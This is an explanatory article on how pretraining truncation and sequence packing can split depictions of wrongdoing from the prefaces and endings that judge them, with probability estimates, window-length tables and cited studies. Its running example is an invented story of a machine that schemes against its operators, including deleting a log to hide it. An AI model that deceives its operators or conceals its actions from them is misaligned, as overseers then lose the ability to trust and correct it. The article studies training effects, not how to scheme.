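# How document truncation and sequence packing separate depictions of wrongdoing from their moral framing in language model pretraining

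## How does pretraining turn documents into training sequences?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers gather a very large collection of documents, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and adjust a neural network until it predicts that text well. Before training, software joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, called training sequences, regardless of where documents begin or end. A cut can therefore separate a passage from the preface that introduced it or the ending that judged it. For most text this loses only a little context, but when the text is about deceit, or about machines that turn on their makers, the model may train on the wrongdoing without the moral judgment that accompanied it. Researchers have measured how such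 cuts affect reading comprehension and factual accuracy. No published experiment appears to test directly whether they change a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways across many situations, so claims about that effect rest on arithmetic and inference.

Suppose a short story about a machine that schemes against its operators is 10,000 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In the first 300 tokens, a preface by the author warns against admiring what follows. In the last 900, the operators discover the scheme and it fails. If training sequences are 8,192 tokens long and a cut happens to fall 908 tokens into the story, one sequence ends with the preface and the opening scene. The next sequence holds tokens 909 to 9,100, which contain only scheming. The third begins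 with the story's ending, followed by the next document, perhaps a page of plumbing advice. Nobody chose where to cut the story, and a cut a thousand tokens later would have put the scheming and its failure in the same sequence.

### Prediction, the context window and the cost of padding

During pretraining the model assigns, at every position in a sequence, a probability to each token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_L, the quantity that training pushes up is

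P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}),

where the bar means "given". Each prediction uses only the tokens to its left in the same sequence. The model keeps no memory of the sequence before, apart from the small change that training on it made to the weights. When it predicts the scheming in the example, the preface is simply absent. The formula also runs in one direction. Even if the ending sits in the same sequence, it cannot inform the prediction of the scenes before it. It is only something that the model learns to predict after them.

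The context window, L, is the length of a training sequence in tokens, and so the most text that can inform a prediction. *SkyLadder* (2025), a study of how the window affects pretraining, notes that the documents in a corpus vary in length and differ from L, so developers have to fit the documents to that length before training.

The obvious method is to give each document its own sequence and fill the remaining space with padding, tokens that carry no content. Developers rarely do this at scale because most of the computation would go to padding. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, has roughly a billion documents, which fill about 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens when joined together. That is an average of about 530 tokens per document. Giving each document its own sequence would take at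 least a billion sequences, nearly four times as many, and padding would fill about three quarters of all positions. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, it would fill about 94 per cent.

Some developers still use padding when they want control over a small set of documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) packs ordinary web documents together into 2,048-token sequences but gives each safety-annotated document its own padded sequence. The padding does not count towards the training objective.

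### Concatenate-then-split

The common solution wastes almost nothing. Ding and colleagues call it concatenate-then-split, and it goes as follows.

1. Convert every document into tokens.
2. Put the documents in random order.
3. Add a special end-of-document marker after each one.
4. Join everything into a single stream.
5. Cut the stream every L tokens, wherever the cut falls.

The marker shows where a document ended, but not where it was cut. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes placing a single marker at each document's true end. Under that convention, the middle piece of the scheming-machine story would contain no marker. The only hint in its 8,192 tokens that the story had a preface or an ending would be that the piece opens mid-scene.

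Ding and colleagues give an example with a window of 8 tokens and five documents, here called A to E, which have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Not counting the markers, the stream is 31 tokens long, so it makes three full sequences and a fourth with one empty position.

| Sequence | Concatenate-then-split | A better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 8 tokens of A | first 8 tokens of A |
| 2 | last 6 of A, first 2 of B | last 6 of A, all of D |
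| 3 | last 5 of B, first 3 of C | all of B |
| 4 | last 2 of C, all of D, all of E | all of C, all of E |

The plain method cuts A, B and C. A is longer than the window and has to be cut somewhere, but the method cuts B and C only because of where they fall in the queue. If the first two tokens of B were its preface, the plain method would put them at the end of a sequence otherwise filled by A and start the next sequence with the rest of B. The better arrangement cuts only A and needs no more sequences. Best-fit packing is an algorithm that finds such arrangements for a billion documents. It cuts only documents longer than L and places the rest into sequences whole.

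Because the cuts are one window length, L, apart, a document no longer than L can be cut at most once. If such a document is a story that opens with a warning and ends with a comeuppance, it breaks into at most two fragments, and each keeps at least some of the framing. Only a document longer than L can produce a sequence that holds just the middle. Framing at only one end is easier to lose, because a single cut can leave a fragment without any.

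Training frameworks can split documents by default. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that NeMo, a widely used framework, fills up a sequence with the start of the next document and splits that document at random unless developers prepare examples of exactly the right length beforehand. The project's developers prepared such examples, partly because the rest of a split document would otherwise start a sequence without the beginning-of-sequence token that most models are designed to receive.

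In Reflection's modified version of the method, developers cut long documents into window-length pieces, shuffle them globally, and choose new random cutting points on every pass through the data. Consecutive pieces of a novel may therefore appear far apart in training. But because the cutting points change, a passage cut off from its preface on the first pass may appear with it on a second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports an average of about one and a half passes per English web token, so only some documents get a second pass.

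### Sharing a sequence with strangers

Most fragments do not fill a sequence alone, so they share it with other documents. Whether those documents affect how the model processes a fragment depends on attention, the operation through which a transformer (the standard design for language models) draws on earlier tokens. For each position, the model computes a weight for every earlier token, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Under ordinary causal masking, a token can attend to everything before it in the sequence, including text from other documents. The last 900 tokens of the scheming-machine story would therefore be part of the context for the plumbing advice.

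Models do not necessarily learn to ignore text before an end-of-document marker. Zhao, Qu and colleagues tested this in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), using models of 1.3 billion parameters. They joined pairs of randomly chosen documents with a marker between them and measured how much attention tokens in the later document gave to 256 tokens of the earlier one. The share fell as the later document went on, but in models trained with causal masking it was still 45 to 52 per cent, averaged over layers, at that document's 256th token. Evenly spread attention would give about half, since the two texts are equally long at that point. The marker clearly did not stop the models from attending to the earlier document, though these models are small and attention weight is an imperfect guide to influence on the prediction.

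Intra-document masking blocks attention between different documents that share a training sequence, so each token draws only on earlier tokens of its own document. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the probability of token j in document i becomes P(d_ij | d_i1, …, d_i(j−1)). *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, compared four masking schemes and adopted intra-document masking after it averaged about one percentage point above causal masking on benchmarks.

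Masking prevents tokens from attending to unrelated documents in the same sequence. It can't restore a preface that was cut off from its document, because the preface's tokens are in another sequence. The middle piece of the scheming-machine story has a sequence to itself, so masking has no effect on it.

### The stages of training and their windows

Window length changes during training. Midtraining usually follows pretraining and is a shorter stage on selected data, often rich in mathematics and code. A long-context stage lengthens the sequences to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, gives the window length and token budget for each stage before post-training. The Reflection report does the same, but treats long-context training as the second half of midtraining.

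| Stage | *Olmo 3*, 7-billion-parameter model | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8,192-token window, 5.9 trillion tokens | 16,384-token window, 23.8 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 8,192-token window, 100 billion tokens | 32K window, 850 billion tokens |
| Long-context stage | 65,536-token window, 50 billion tokens | 512K window, 100 billion tokens |

By these budgets, the smaller Olmo 3 model processed about 99 per cent of its tokens in windows of 8,192, and Beam processed about 96 per cent in windows of 16,384. A finished model's advertised context length, a million tokens in Beam's case, is therefore a poor guide to how much of a document the model could process at once during most of its training. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes 8,192 tokens as the window that most pretraining still uses.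 It calculates that *Moby-Dick*, without its chapter headings, is 283,267 tokens long and would be split into 35 fragments at that size. With windows of 65,536 tokens, the book would need five.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes one exception, a stage of training on trillions of tokens with a window of 262,144 tokens. The model's developers chose best-fit packing partly to avoid losing the beginning of a document, where a preface would appear. They call this loss head-side truncation.

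Most stories fit whole into the 65,536-token sequences of the long-context stage, but the stage can help only with the texts developers include in it. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports budgets for this stage of 20 billion to 800 billion tokens, with long texts typically making up only 25 to 30 per cent of the data. For Olmo 3 the figure was 34 per cent, and those texts were scientific papers and other PDFs on scientific subjects. Freeburg points out that the pool of long documents has no category for books or other long-form prose. The remaining two thirds of the data repeated the midtraining mix, in which documents average a little over 400 tokens. Long fiction would therefore have had little chance to benefit. Reflection, by contrast, lists books among its long-context material.

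Post-training data consists of prompts with model answers, comparisons between answers, and tasks on which the model earns a reward. Lengths depend on the task, and developers have less reason to truncate examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) packed several documents into each 8,192-token sequence during midtraining. For a later round of fine-tuning, at a length of 1,280 tokens, the researchers turned packing off because it changes which examples the model processes together and would have made their comparisons harder to interpret.

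### Where moral framing stands

Moral framing is text that indicates how a reader should judge a depicted act, and how truncation and packing affect it depends on its position. The scheming-machine story has framing in its preface, before the passage. Content warnings and the opening paragraph of a court report also frame what follows them. Because the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, only framing that comes before the passage can shape the model's predictions throughout the passage, and only if no cut separates the two.

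Moral framing can also appear within the passage, as a narrator's aside or another character's objection. Because it is close to the wrongdoing, a cut is less likely to separate them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* creates such framing artificially by inserting a reflection into the document. It also blocks the text after the reflection from attending to it and adjusts the position numbering as if the reflection were not there. The model learns to produce the reflection from the text before it, but the reflection does not affect its predictions for the rest of the document. An ordinary narrator's aside is not masked in this way, so it can influence predictions for all the text that follows it in the sequence.

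Framing that comes after the passage includes outcomes, epilogues and the moral of a fable. Many stories place their judgement here, often thousands of tokens after the deed. A cut between the two removes training in predicting that such schemes end badly.

The last position is outside the document, such as in a hostile review, a site header that reads "cautionary tales", or the section where a library shelves the book. Some of this framing disappears before packing begins. C4, an influential web corpus, kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation, and Freeburg observes that this rule discards headings, which seldom end in a full stop. A review usually survives as a separate document, but random ordering makes it very unlikely to share a sequence with the story it condemns. Zhao and colleagues also tried packing similar documents together, which might in principle place a review next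 to that story. Intra-document masking would then stop the model from connecting the two within the sequence, because it blocks attention between documents whether or not they are related.

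## How often is a passage separated from the text that judges it?

Nobody appears to have counted how often packing separates a depiction of wrongdoing from its moral framing. The frequency depends on window length, document length, and the framing distance d, the number of tokens between a passage and the framing that judges it. Developers publish window lengths and researchers have sampled document lengths, but an estimate has to assume the framing distances, so it can be wrong about real stories even if the arithmetic is correct.

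### The chance that a cut falls in the gap

Under concatenate-then-split, a story can begin at any of L positions relative to the cuts, and because the documents are in random order, each position is about equally likely. If d tokens lie between a passage and its framing, a cut falls in that gap for d of the L positions. The probability of separation is therefore

P = d / L when d is less than L, and P = 1 when d is L or more.

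The rule is the same for a preface d tokens before the passage and for a moral d tokens after it.

In the narrative works that Freeburg measured, chapter headings and other breaks made by the author are 3,078 tokens apart on average, so 3,000 tokens is about one short chapter. If a passage and its judgement are that far apart, a 4,096-token window separates the two 73 per cent of the time, an 8,192-token window 37 per cent, and a 16,384-token window 18 per cent. If they are three chapters apart, at 9,000 tokens, the two shorter windows always separate them and the longest does so 55 per cent of the time.

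The length of a passage also matters, because its end is further from a preface than its beginning. If a passage of m tokens starts d tokens after its framing, and d + m is no more than the window length L, cuts separate an average share of (d + m/2) / L of the passage from the framing. The calculation is longer for the scheming-machine story, because its 8,800 tokens of scheming exceed some windows and can be cut more than once.

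| Window | Scheming without the preface | Scheming without preface or ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 77% | 53% |
| 8,192 tokens | 53% | 7% |
| 16,384 tokens | 27% | 0% |

These averages count the preface as present even if only its last words survive. The ending is missing as often as the preface. A sequence can lack both only if the text between them is longer than the window, which is why the last column falls so steeply. In the original example at 8,192 tokens, about one cut in thirteen produces a sequence that contains only scheming.

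When developers choose new cut points on each pass, as Reflection does, the chance that two independent passes both separate the passage from its framing is (d/L)², or about 3 per cent for a distance d of 3,000 tokens and a window L of 16,384. The model still trains on the separated version in 18 per cent of passes, so repeating the data adds framed copies without removing the unframed ones.

Even when a passage and its framing stay together, the framing may have little influence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a design in which five of every six attention layers reach back only 512 tokens. Only the remaining layers can connect a passage directly to a preface 3,000 tokens earlier, although information can also travel through the other layers in shorter steps. The formula gives the chance that the framing is available to the model, which is an upper limit on the chance that the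 model uses it.

### How much of a document shares a sequence with its opening

Framing often comes at the beginning of a document, so a passage can lose its framing when it falls in a later sequence. If a document has n tokens and is longer than the sequence length L, concatenate-then-split makes the first cut an average of L/2 tokens into it. On average, then, only a fraction L/(2n) of the document's tokens share a sequence with its opening. If developers instead start the first chunk at the document's beginning, as best-fit packing does, that chunk is always L tokens long and the fraction doubles to L/n.

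With a window of 8,192 tokens, concatenate-then-split puts about 1.4 per cent of *Moby-Dick* in the same sequence as its opening. This rises to 2.9 per cent if the book starts at the beginning of a sequence. The ending benefits less, because the last of the book's 35 fragments contains only the remaining 4,739 tokens, or 1.7 per cent of the book.

A document shorter than the window is often not cut at all. Under concatenate-then-split, on average, a share 1 − n/(2L) of its tokens stays in the same window as its opening. The following shares come from applying the two formulas to the median lengths Freeburg reports for three public collections and to the length of *Moby-Dick*.

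| Document | Length in tokens | Window 4,096 | Window 8,192 | Window 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median page in C4, a web corpus | 244 | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Median converted PDF in Dolma 3 | 5,056 | 41% | 69% | 85% |
| Median book in Dolma | 77,297 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11% |
| *Moby-Dick* | 283,267 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Some of these lengths are more reliable than others. Freeburg acknowledges that seven of the ten published rows can't be regenerated because the original run left no record of them, and re-measured six rows afterwards. The C4 row held up in a new sample of 17,563 documents. The new book sample contained only 54 books, and the median length of the PDFs was about half the published figure. A book is still hundreds of times longer than a typical web page, so the main contrast remains.

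A small simulation by Freeburg gave similar results for fiction. Freeburg packed narrative works end to end in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and only 11.2 per cent of the sequences crossed from one book into another. Nearly all the rest contained neither the opening nor the close of a book, so they would lack a preface or a final reckoning but could still include a comment from within the chapter.

### Documents cut and tokens affected

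The share of documents that a packing method cuts is a poor measure of the share of text that loses context, because cuts are more likely to land in long documents, which contain more text. Each cut divides at most one document, so the number of divided documents cannot exceed the number of sequences. For RefinedWeb, which has roughly a billion documents, the sequence counts of Ding and colleagues imply that concatenate-then-split divides at most 26 per cent of documents at a window of 2,048 tokens and at most 6.5 per cent at 8,192.

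Freeburg drew new samples of about 8 million tokens each from three web corpora and counted the complete stretches of 8,192 tokens that fitted inside single documents. There were 23 in C4, 62 in FineWeb and 138 in DCLM. FineWeb and DCLM are newer collections that keep more of each page. The counts put limits on how many documents reached that length and how much of the text they held, and they show how different these two shares can be.

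| Corpus | Documents of 8,192 tokens or more | Share of all tokens in them |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | at most 0.13% | 2–5% |
| FineWeb | at most 0.5% | 6–13% |
| DCLM | at most 2.0% | 14–28% |

In DCLM, at most one document in fifty is too long for the window, but those documents hold at least a seventh of the text. The samples came from the start of each dataset, so a random draw could give somewhat different figures.

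Other corpora have the same imbalance. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a Tamil-first model whose documents average about 570 tokens, yet documents longer than 4,096 tokens held 20 per cent of the tokens in its main training stage. *German FinBERT* (2023), on a German language model with a limit of 512 tokens, considered discarding everything beyond the limit. That would have shortened almost 40 per cent of the documents and removed 53 per cent of the tokens. Packing keeps that text in training but separates much of it from the opening of its document.

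A typical web page is short, which limits how often a passage is separated from its framing. The highest median length among the web corpora in Freeburg's census is 614 tokens, and on a page of that length the framing can be at most 614 tokens from the passage. A window of 8,192 tokens would therefore separate the two at most 7.5 per cent of the time. Most of the risk lies in the minority of documents that run to thousands of tokens.

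### Windows in current models

That risk is more serious for some models than others. Freeburg calculates that four model families, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, processed over 95 per cent of their pretraining tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens or fewer. The Olmo 3 technical report gives matching figures for the 7-billion-parameter model. The figures for the other three families are Freeburg's reading of their developers' reports.

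Some recent models still do most of their pretraining with a shorter context window and lengthen it later. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a main pretraining stage at 4K tokens, followed by extensions to 32K and 128K. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion tokens to the stage that extends the window to a million tokens. For the Tamil model, Kumaresan and colleagues estimated that a window of 8,192 throughout would have required 9 to 17 per cent more computation than one of 4,096. Four fifths of the main stage's tokens were in documents that fitted the shorter window, so they used the longer one only in the final stage. This added only 1 to 2 per cent to the computation.

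*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a very different schedule, in which training started at 4K tokens and moved through 16K and 64K to a million. The smaller of its two models, Flash, used dense attention for its first trillion tokens. Its developers then introduced sparse attention, which uses only part of the earlier text, at a length of 64K and kept it for the rest of the 32-trillion-token run. They do not give the number of tokens at each length, but the schedule suggests that Flash processed about 31 trillion tokens in windows of 64K or more. If so, Freeburg's 95 per cent describes an earlier generation of models and no longer applies to at least one major developer.

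| Model | Main window | Share of tokens at that window | Chance of losing framing 3,000 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 | over 99% | 73% |
| Qwen3 | 4,096 | about 97% | 73% |
| Agaram 2.5B | 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 3 | 8,192 | about 95% | 37% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 8,192 | about 99% | 37% |
| Beam | 16,384 | about 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64K or more | about 97% (inferred) | under 5% |

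The last column applies d/L as if every developer cut at random. That is close to what happened for Beam, but the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too high because its developers also arranged documents to minimise truncation. Under random cuts, even the median book in Dolma would have about 42 per cent of its text in the same sequence as its opening at 64K, compared with 5.3 per cent at 8,192.

### The retreat of books

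Packing divides books more than any other kind of document, but their share of open training data has fallen. According to Freeburg, books made up roughly 15 per cent of The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, and 4.5 per cent of the training mixture for the first LLaMA model in 2023. They supplied 6 billion of the 3,059 billion tokens in Dolma in 2024, or about 0.2 per cent. Its successor, Dolma 3, has no books source. Beam's pretraining mixture has no separate category for books either, though its remainder category, which makes up 0.65 per cent of the tokens, could contain some.

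The total depends heavily on how much of the corpus is books. If the median book in Dolma stands in for all books, about 95 per cent of book text appears without the book's opening when the window is 8,192 tokens. That would be about 14 per cent of all tokens in a corpus like The Pile, but less than 0.2 per cent in Dolma. Only some of those tokens depict wrongdoing, and only some of the missing openings contain a judgement, so the share of text separated from its moral framing must be smaller still.

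A corpus's composition can understate how often a model trains on its books, because developers repeat material they value. Kumaresan and colleagues had only 480 million tokens of modern literary books for their earlier, smaller model and repeated them 3.7 times, so books made up about 6 per cent of the 30 billion tokens in its initial training run. Developers of closed models rarely publish their data mixtures, so the decline in open corpora may not describe the data used to train the most widely used systems.

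### Framing that disappears before packing

Packing can only separate text that remains after extraction, the conversion of a web page or scanned book into plain text. C4's punctuation rule, which discards most headings, would also delete a content warning such as "Contains scenes of abuse" if it had no full stop. Freeburg notes that the creators of The Pile called the rule "too aggressive". The extractor behind DCLM keeps about 10 per cent more text than a common alternative, including some section titles. A heading that labels a story as a cautionary tale might therefore remain in DCLM but be lost from C4, before developers choose a window length. The developers of Llama 3 removed Markdown symbols, which leaves a heading's words but not the mark that identifies them as a heading.

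Kumaresan and colleagues checked ten scanned documents that had passed their quality scoring, and found that the software had interleaved the lines of two columns in three of them. In such a document, a narrator's comment might land in the middle of an unrelated sentence. The number of tokens between the comment and the passage it judges would hardly change, but the comment would no longer read as a judgement on anything.

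Websites can also separate a passage from the text that judges it. If a site publishes a novel one chapter to a page, a crawler collects each chapter as a separate document. The preface stays with the first chapter and the moral reckoning with the last, and no packing method reunites them because each chapter already counts as a complete document. Document-length statistics would show only short, uncut documents, so an estimate based on cuts alone would be too low for serial fiction.

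### Counting instead of estimating

The framing distance is the weakest part of the estimate. A fable may state its moral in the last line, while a news report on a fraud trial may give the verdict in its first sentence. In a forum thread, the condemnation may come in the next reply, fifty replies later, or never. The distance matters little for a page of a few hundred tokens, which is unlikely to be cut. For a book, it matters only whether the nearest judgement is in the same few chapters. The estimate is most uncertain for documents of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of tokens, such as short stories, long magazine articles and busy threads. Measurements from an annotated sample could replace the assumed distances.

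1. Draw documents from an open corpus in groups by genre and length, with extra weight on long documents, since they hold a large share of the text.
2. Run a classifier to find documents that may depict deceit, violence or a misbehaving machine.
3. Have two annotators independently mark where each depiction starts and ends, and every piece of text that judges it. They should also record depictions that the document never judges, because packing cannot remove framing that was never there.
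4. Measure the distance from each token of the depiction to the nearest framing before it and the nearest framing after it.
5. Pack the whole corpus with the developer's own software, tokenizer and window, and record which tokens still share a sequence with their framing.

Estimating each group's percentage to within five points at 95 per cent confidence would require about 385 depictions, each from a different document, or about 1,900 across five groups. The classifier saves labour. Without it, annotators would have to read more than 19,000 documents to fill a single group if one document in fifty depicted wrongdoing.

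A classifier can also bias the count, particularly if it recognises wrongdoing by the words of condemnation around it. Annotators would then see too many depictions with nearby framing and too few without any. Kumaresan and colleagues found a comparable fault in a filter for scanned text. One of the filter's rules had seemed safe because it rarely rejected clean samples, but when reviewers read 41 passages it had rejected, 37 were usable. Annotators should therefore also read a random sample of the documents the classifier does not flag.

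For some models, researchers would not need to simulate packing. Reflection assembled Beam's pretraining sequences in their exact order before training began, and linked every stretch of tokens to its source document. With that record and a set of annotated documents, Reflection could look up which sequences contained each depiction and whether they also contained its framing. It should report separate figures for framing that comes before the depiction and framing that comes after.

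## What does the model learn differently when a preface or an ending is missing?

A model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so when the preface is missing, it has to predict the passage from less information. A missing ending doesn't change the model's predictions of the passage, but the model no longer learns to predict the ending from the passage.

### Which predictions a cut changes

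Developers measure prediction error as loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats. A token that the model considered 90 per cent likely costs 0.105 nats, and one that it considered 10 per cent likely costs 2.3. If F is a preface, S the passage it introduces and E the ending, the loss on an intact document is

−ln P(F) − ln P(S | F) − ln P(E | F, S).

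A cut removes whatever lies on its far side from the "given" part of these terms.

| Framing cut off | The model predicts the passage from | The model predicts the ending from |
|---|---|---|
| None | the preface | the preface and the passage |
| Preface | no earlier part | the passage |
| Ending | the preface | no earlier part |
| Both | no earlier part | no earlier part |

A cut straight after the preface also affects far more predictions than a cut just before the ending. In the scheming-machine story, the first changes the context for 8,800 tokens of scheming and 900 tokens of ending, while the second changes it only for the ending.

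When a sequence stops while the scheme is succeeding, the model gets one fewer example of a scheme that leads to discovery. The cutoff does not train it to expect success, because there is nothing to predict after the last token and the end-of-document marker appears only where the story really ends. A missing preface has a more direct effect, because the model still trains on every line of the scheming, but without the warning.

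### An average over possible framings

Suppose a fragment opens in the middle of a conversation between a machine and its operator. It could come from a cautionary tale, a technical manual or something else. Training rewards the model for matching how often each continuation follows that visible text across the whole corpus, whatever the source. The best prediction is therefore an average:

P(y | s) = Σ_f P(y | f, s) × P(f | s),

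where s is the visible text, y a possible continuation and f a possible framing. Each framing counts in proportion to how likely the visible text makes it.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to learning from examples in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* argues that a model has to infer a document's hidden concept to continue it coherently. They proved that such inference can explain learning from prompts when the training data is a mixture of simple random processes, and small networks trained on synthetic data of that kind did learn from prompts. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the general formula, with an integral over concepts in place of the sum over framings. Real corpora are much messier than the synthetic data, so a trained model only approximates this formula.

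As an invented example, suppose the next line is deceitful with probability 0.9 in a cautionary tale and 0.1 in a manual, and the fragment must come from one or the other. If its style makes the tale 95 per cent likely, the model should average the two and give deceit a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the style gives no clue, so that both are equally likely, the average is 0.5.

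| Probability of a tale, given the visible text | Predicted probability of deceit | Extra loss without the preface |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 nats |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.25 nats |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.08 nats |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.02 nats |

The last column compares the average loss on the next line with the 0.325 nats that a model would incur if it knew the framing. The difference is the mutual information between the framing and the continuation, given the visible text. It is small when the style already reveals the genre, as the style of fiction often does within a few sentences.

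In this example the warning makes deceit more likely, since readers of a cautionary tale about a scheming machine should expect it to scheme. Removing the preface therefore changes what the model can associate the deceit with, rather than making it predict more deceit in the tale. With the preface visible, the model can learn that machines deceive their operators in cautionary tales. Without it, the model has to rely on the remaining clues, such as the narrative style or the fact that one speaker is an AI. If it relies mostly on the speaker, it may also expect deceit from AI speakers in texts that are not cautionary tales. Experiments are needed to test whether real models generalise this way, because it doesn't follow from the formula alone.

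Cuts can also change what the model infers from a missing preface. Suppose tales and manuals are equally common, half of the tales have a preface and no manual does. In an uncut corpus, one in three texts without a preface is a tale, so the model should give deceit a probability of 0.37. Then suppose cuts remove half of the prefaces, and the model cannot tell a cut from a true beginning. Tales now make up a larger share of the texts without a preface, and the probability of deceit rises to 0.44. A real model can sometimes recognise a cut, for example when a sequence opens in mid-sentence.

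Training on fragments doesn't necessarily worsen the model's predictions when a preface is present. A large enough model with enough data could learn both P(y | s) and P(y | f, s), which are different quantities. It might need P(y | s) because users often give a model text with no introduction. In practice, though, every fragment takes up training that could have taught the model how a preface affects what follows.

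Some direct evidence shows that removing earlier text changes a model's predictions, but it comes only from models that had already finished training. Freeburg deleted chapter headings, which were bare labels such as "CHAPTER IV.", from novels and other prose and measured how well five models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters predicted later paragraphs. Without the headings, the loss rose in all five models, but only by 0.22 to 0.58 thousandths of a nat per byte, or roughly one to three thousandths of a nat per token. A preface that condemns the main character carries much more information than a chapter number, so its absence could matter more, but Freeburg didn't test prefaces.

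### A hidden first symbol

Ding and colleagues use a simplified random process to show how a missing beginning can damage a model even with unlimited training data. Each "document" is a string of zeros and ones. The first symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every later symbol independently copies the first with probability p and otherwise takes the opposite value. The first symbol is like a preface that states the theme, and the later symbols are like sentences that usually fit it.

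Model A trains on complete strings, while Model B trains on strings cut after the first symbol and so never learns how that symbol relates to the others. Ding and colleagues test both models on complete strings. Model A has learned to copy the first symbol, but Model B treats it as another noisy copy of a symbol it cannot observe.

If p is 0.9, Model A always predicts a repeat of the first symbol with probability 0.9, and its expected loss is

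−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats.

After one symbol, Model B reasons that the next will match if both are faithful copies of the hidden symbol or both are unfaithful. It gives a match the probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The true probability is still 0.9, so its expected loss is

−0.9 ln 0.82 − 0.1 ln 0.18 = 0.350 nats,

which is about 8 per cent higher.

Ding and colleagues' formula also lets us calculate how the damage changes as more symbols become visible. When p is 0.6, the later symbols are much weaker clues to the first.

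| Symbols observed | Extra loss, p = 0.9 | Extra loss, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The damage at p = 0.9 gets worse before it fades. The second symbol contradicts the first one time in ten. When it does, Model B gives the two equal weight and falls back to a probability of 0.5, whereas Model A keeps relying on the first symbol. Most later symbols agree with the first, so Model B can infer the hidden symbol by majority, and the repeated cues make up for the missing one. When p is 0.6, the cues are so weak that five of them barely help. The missing symbol does less damage at first, but the damage lasts longer.

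A novel whose narrator keeps calling the machine treacherous is like the first case. The model could infer the judgement from a page or two of the text, even without the preface. A deadpan satire is closer to the second, because the preface may be the only place where the author says the narrator is a villain. The comparison is loose, since later sentences don't copy a moral judgement the way they copy a symbol.

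Model B is also an extreme case because every string in its training data is truncated, whereas ordinary packing leaves many prefaces attached. With a window of 8,192 tokens, two passages 3,000 tokens apart have a 37 per cent chance of being separated. If cuts removed the first symbol from only that share of strings, and nothing distinguished cut strings from complete ones, the extra loss after one symbol would be 1.3 per cent instead of 7.7. The extra loss would disappear if a special token marked every true beginning and the model had enough data.

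Ding and colleagues expect real models to behave somewhat like Model B, ignoring context even when it is present. The process shows only that such damage is possible in principle, so they also trained models to compare the packing methods.

### How an ending can train the passage before it

A missing ending can change how the model represents the passage internally, even though it does not change how well the model can predict the passage. At every position the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that attention makes available at later positions. If the hidden states from the scheming help to predict the machine's downfall, training strengthens whatever produced them. Training makes this adjustment using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss.

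Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a double sum:

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j,

where ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j greater than i carry the influence of later predictions on earlier computations. In an intact story, some of them link the loss on the ending to the computations on the scheming. If a cut falls between the two, all of those terms vanish, even though the loss on the scheming itself is unchanged.

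Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways a hidden state could come to help later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is no use for the next token because it will help later. While processing a scene in which the machine deletes a log, the model might store a clue about how the operators will catch the machine. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help later. Recognising the deletion as concealment would improve predictions of both the next sentence and the ending. Losing the ending would remove much of the training signal for pre-caching but leave the breadcrumbs mostly intact.

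To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models without the gradients from later losses to earlier hidden states, a method they call myopic training. On a synthetic task that required preparation, ordinary models made almost no errors, while myopic models did little better than one that always answered zero. The difference was much smaller on natural language. With a 124-million-parameter model and sequences of 64 tokens, ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 nats and myopic training 3.40. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size in tests of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the researchers adapted existing models for those tests rather than training new ones.

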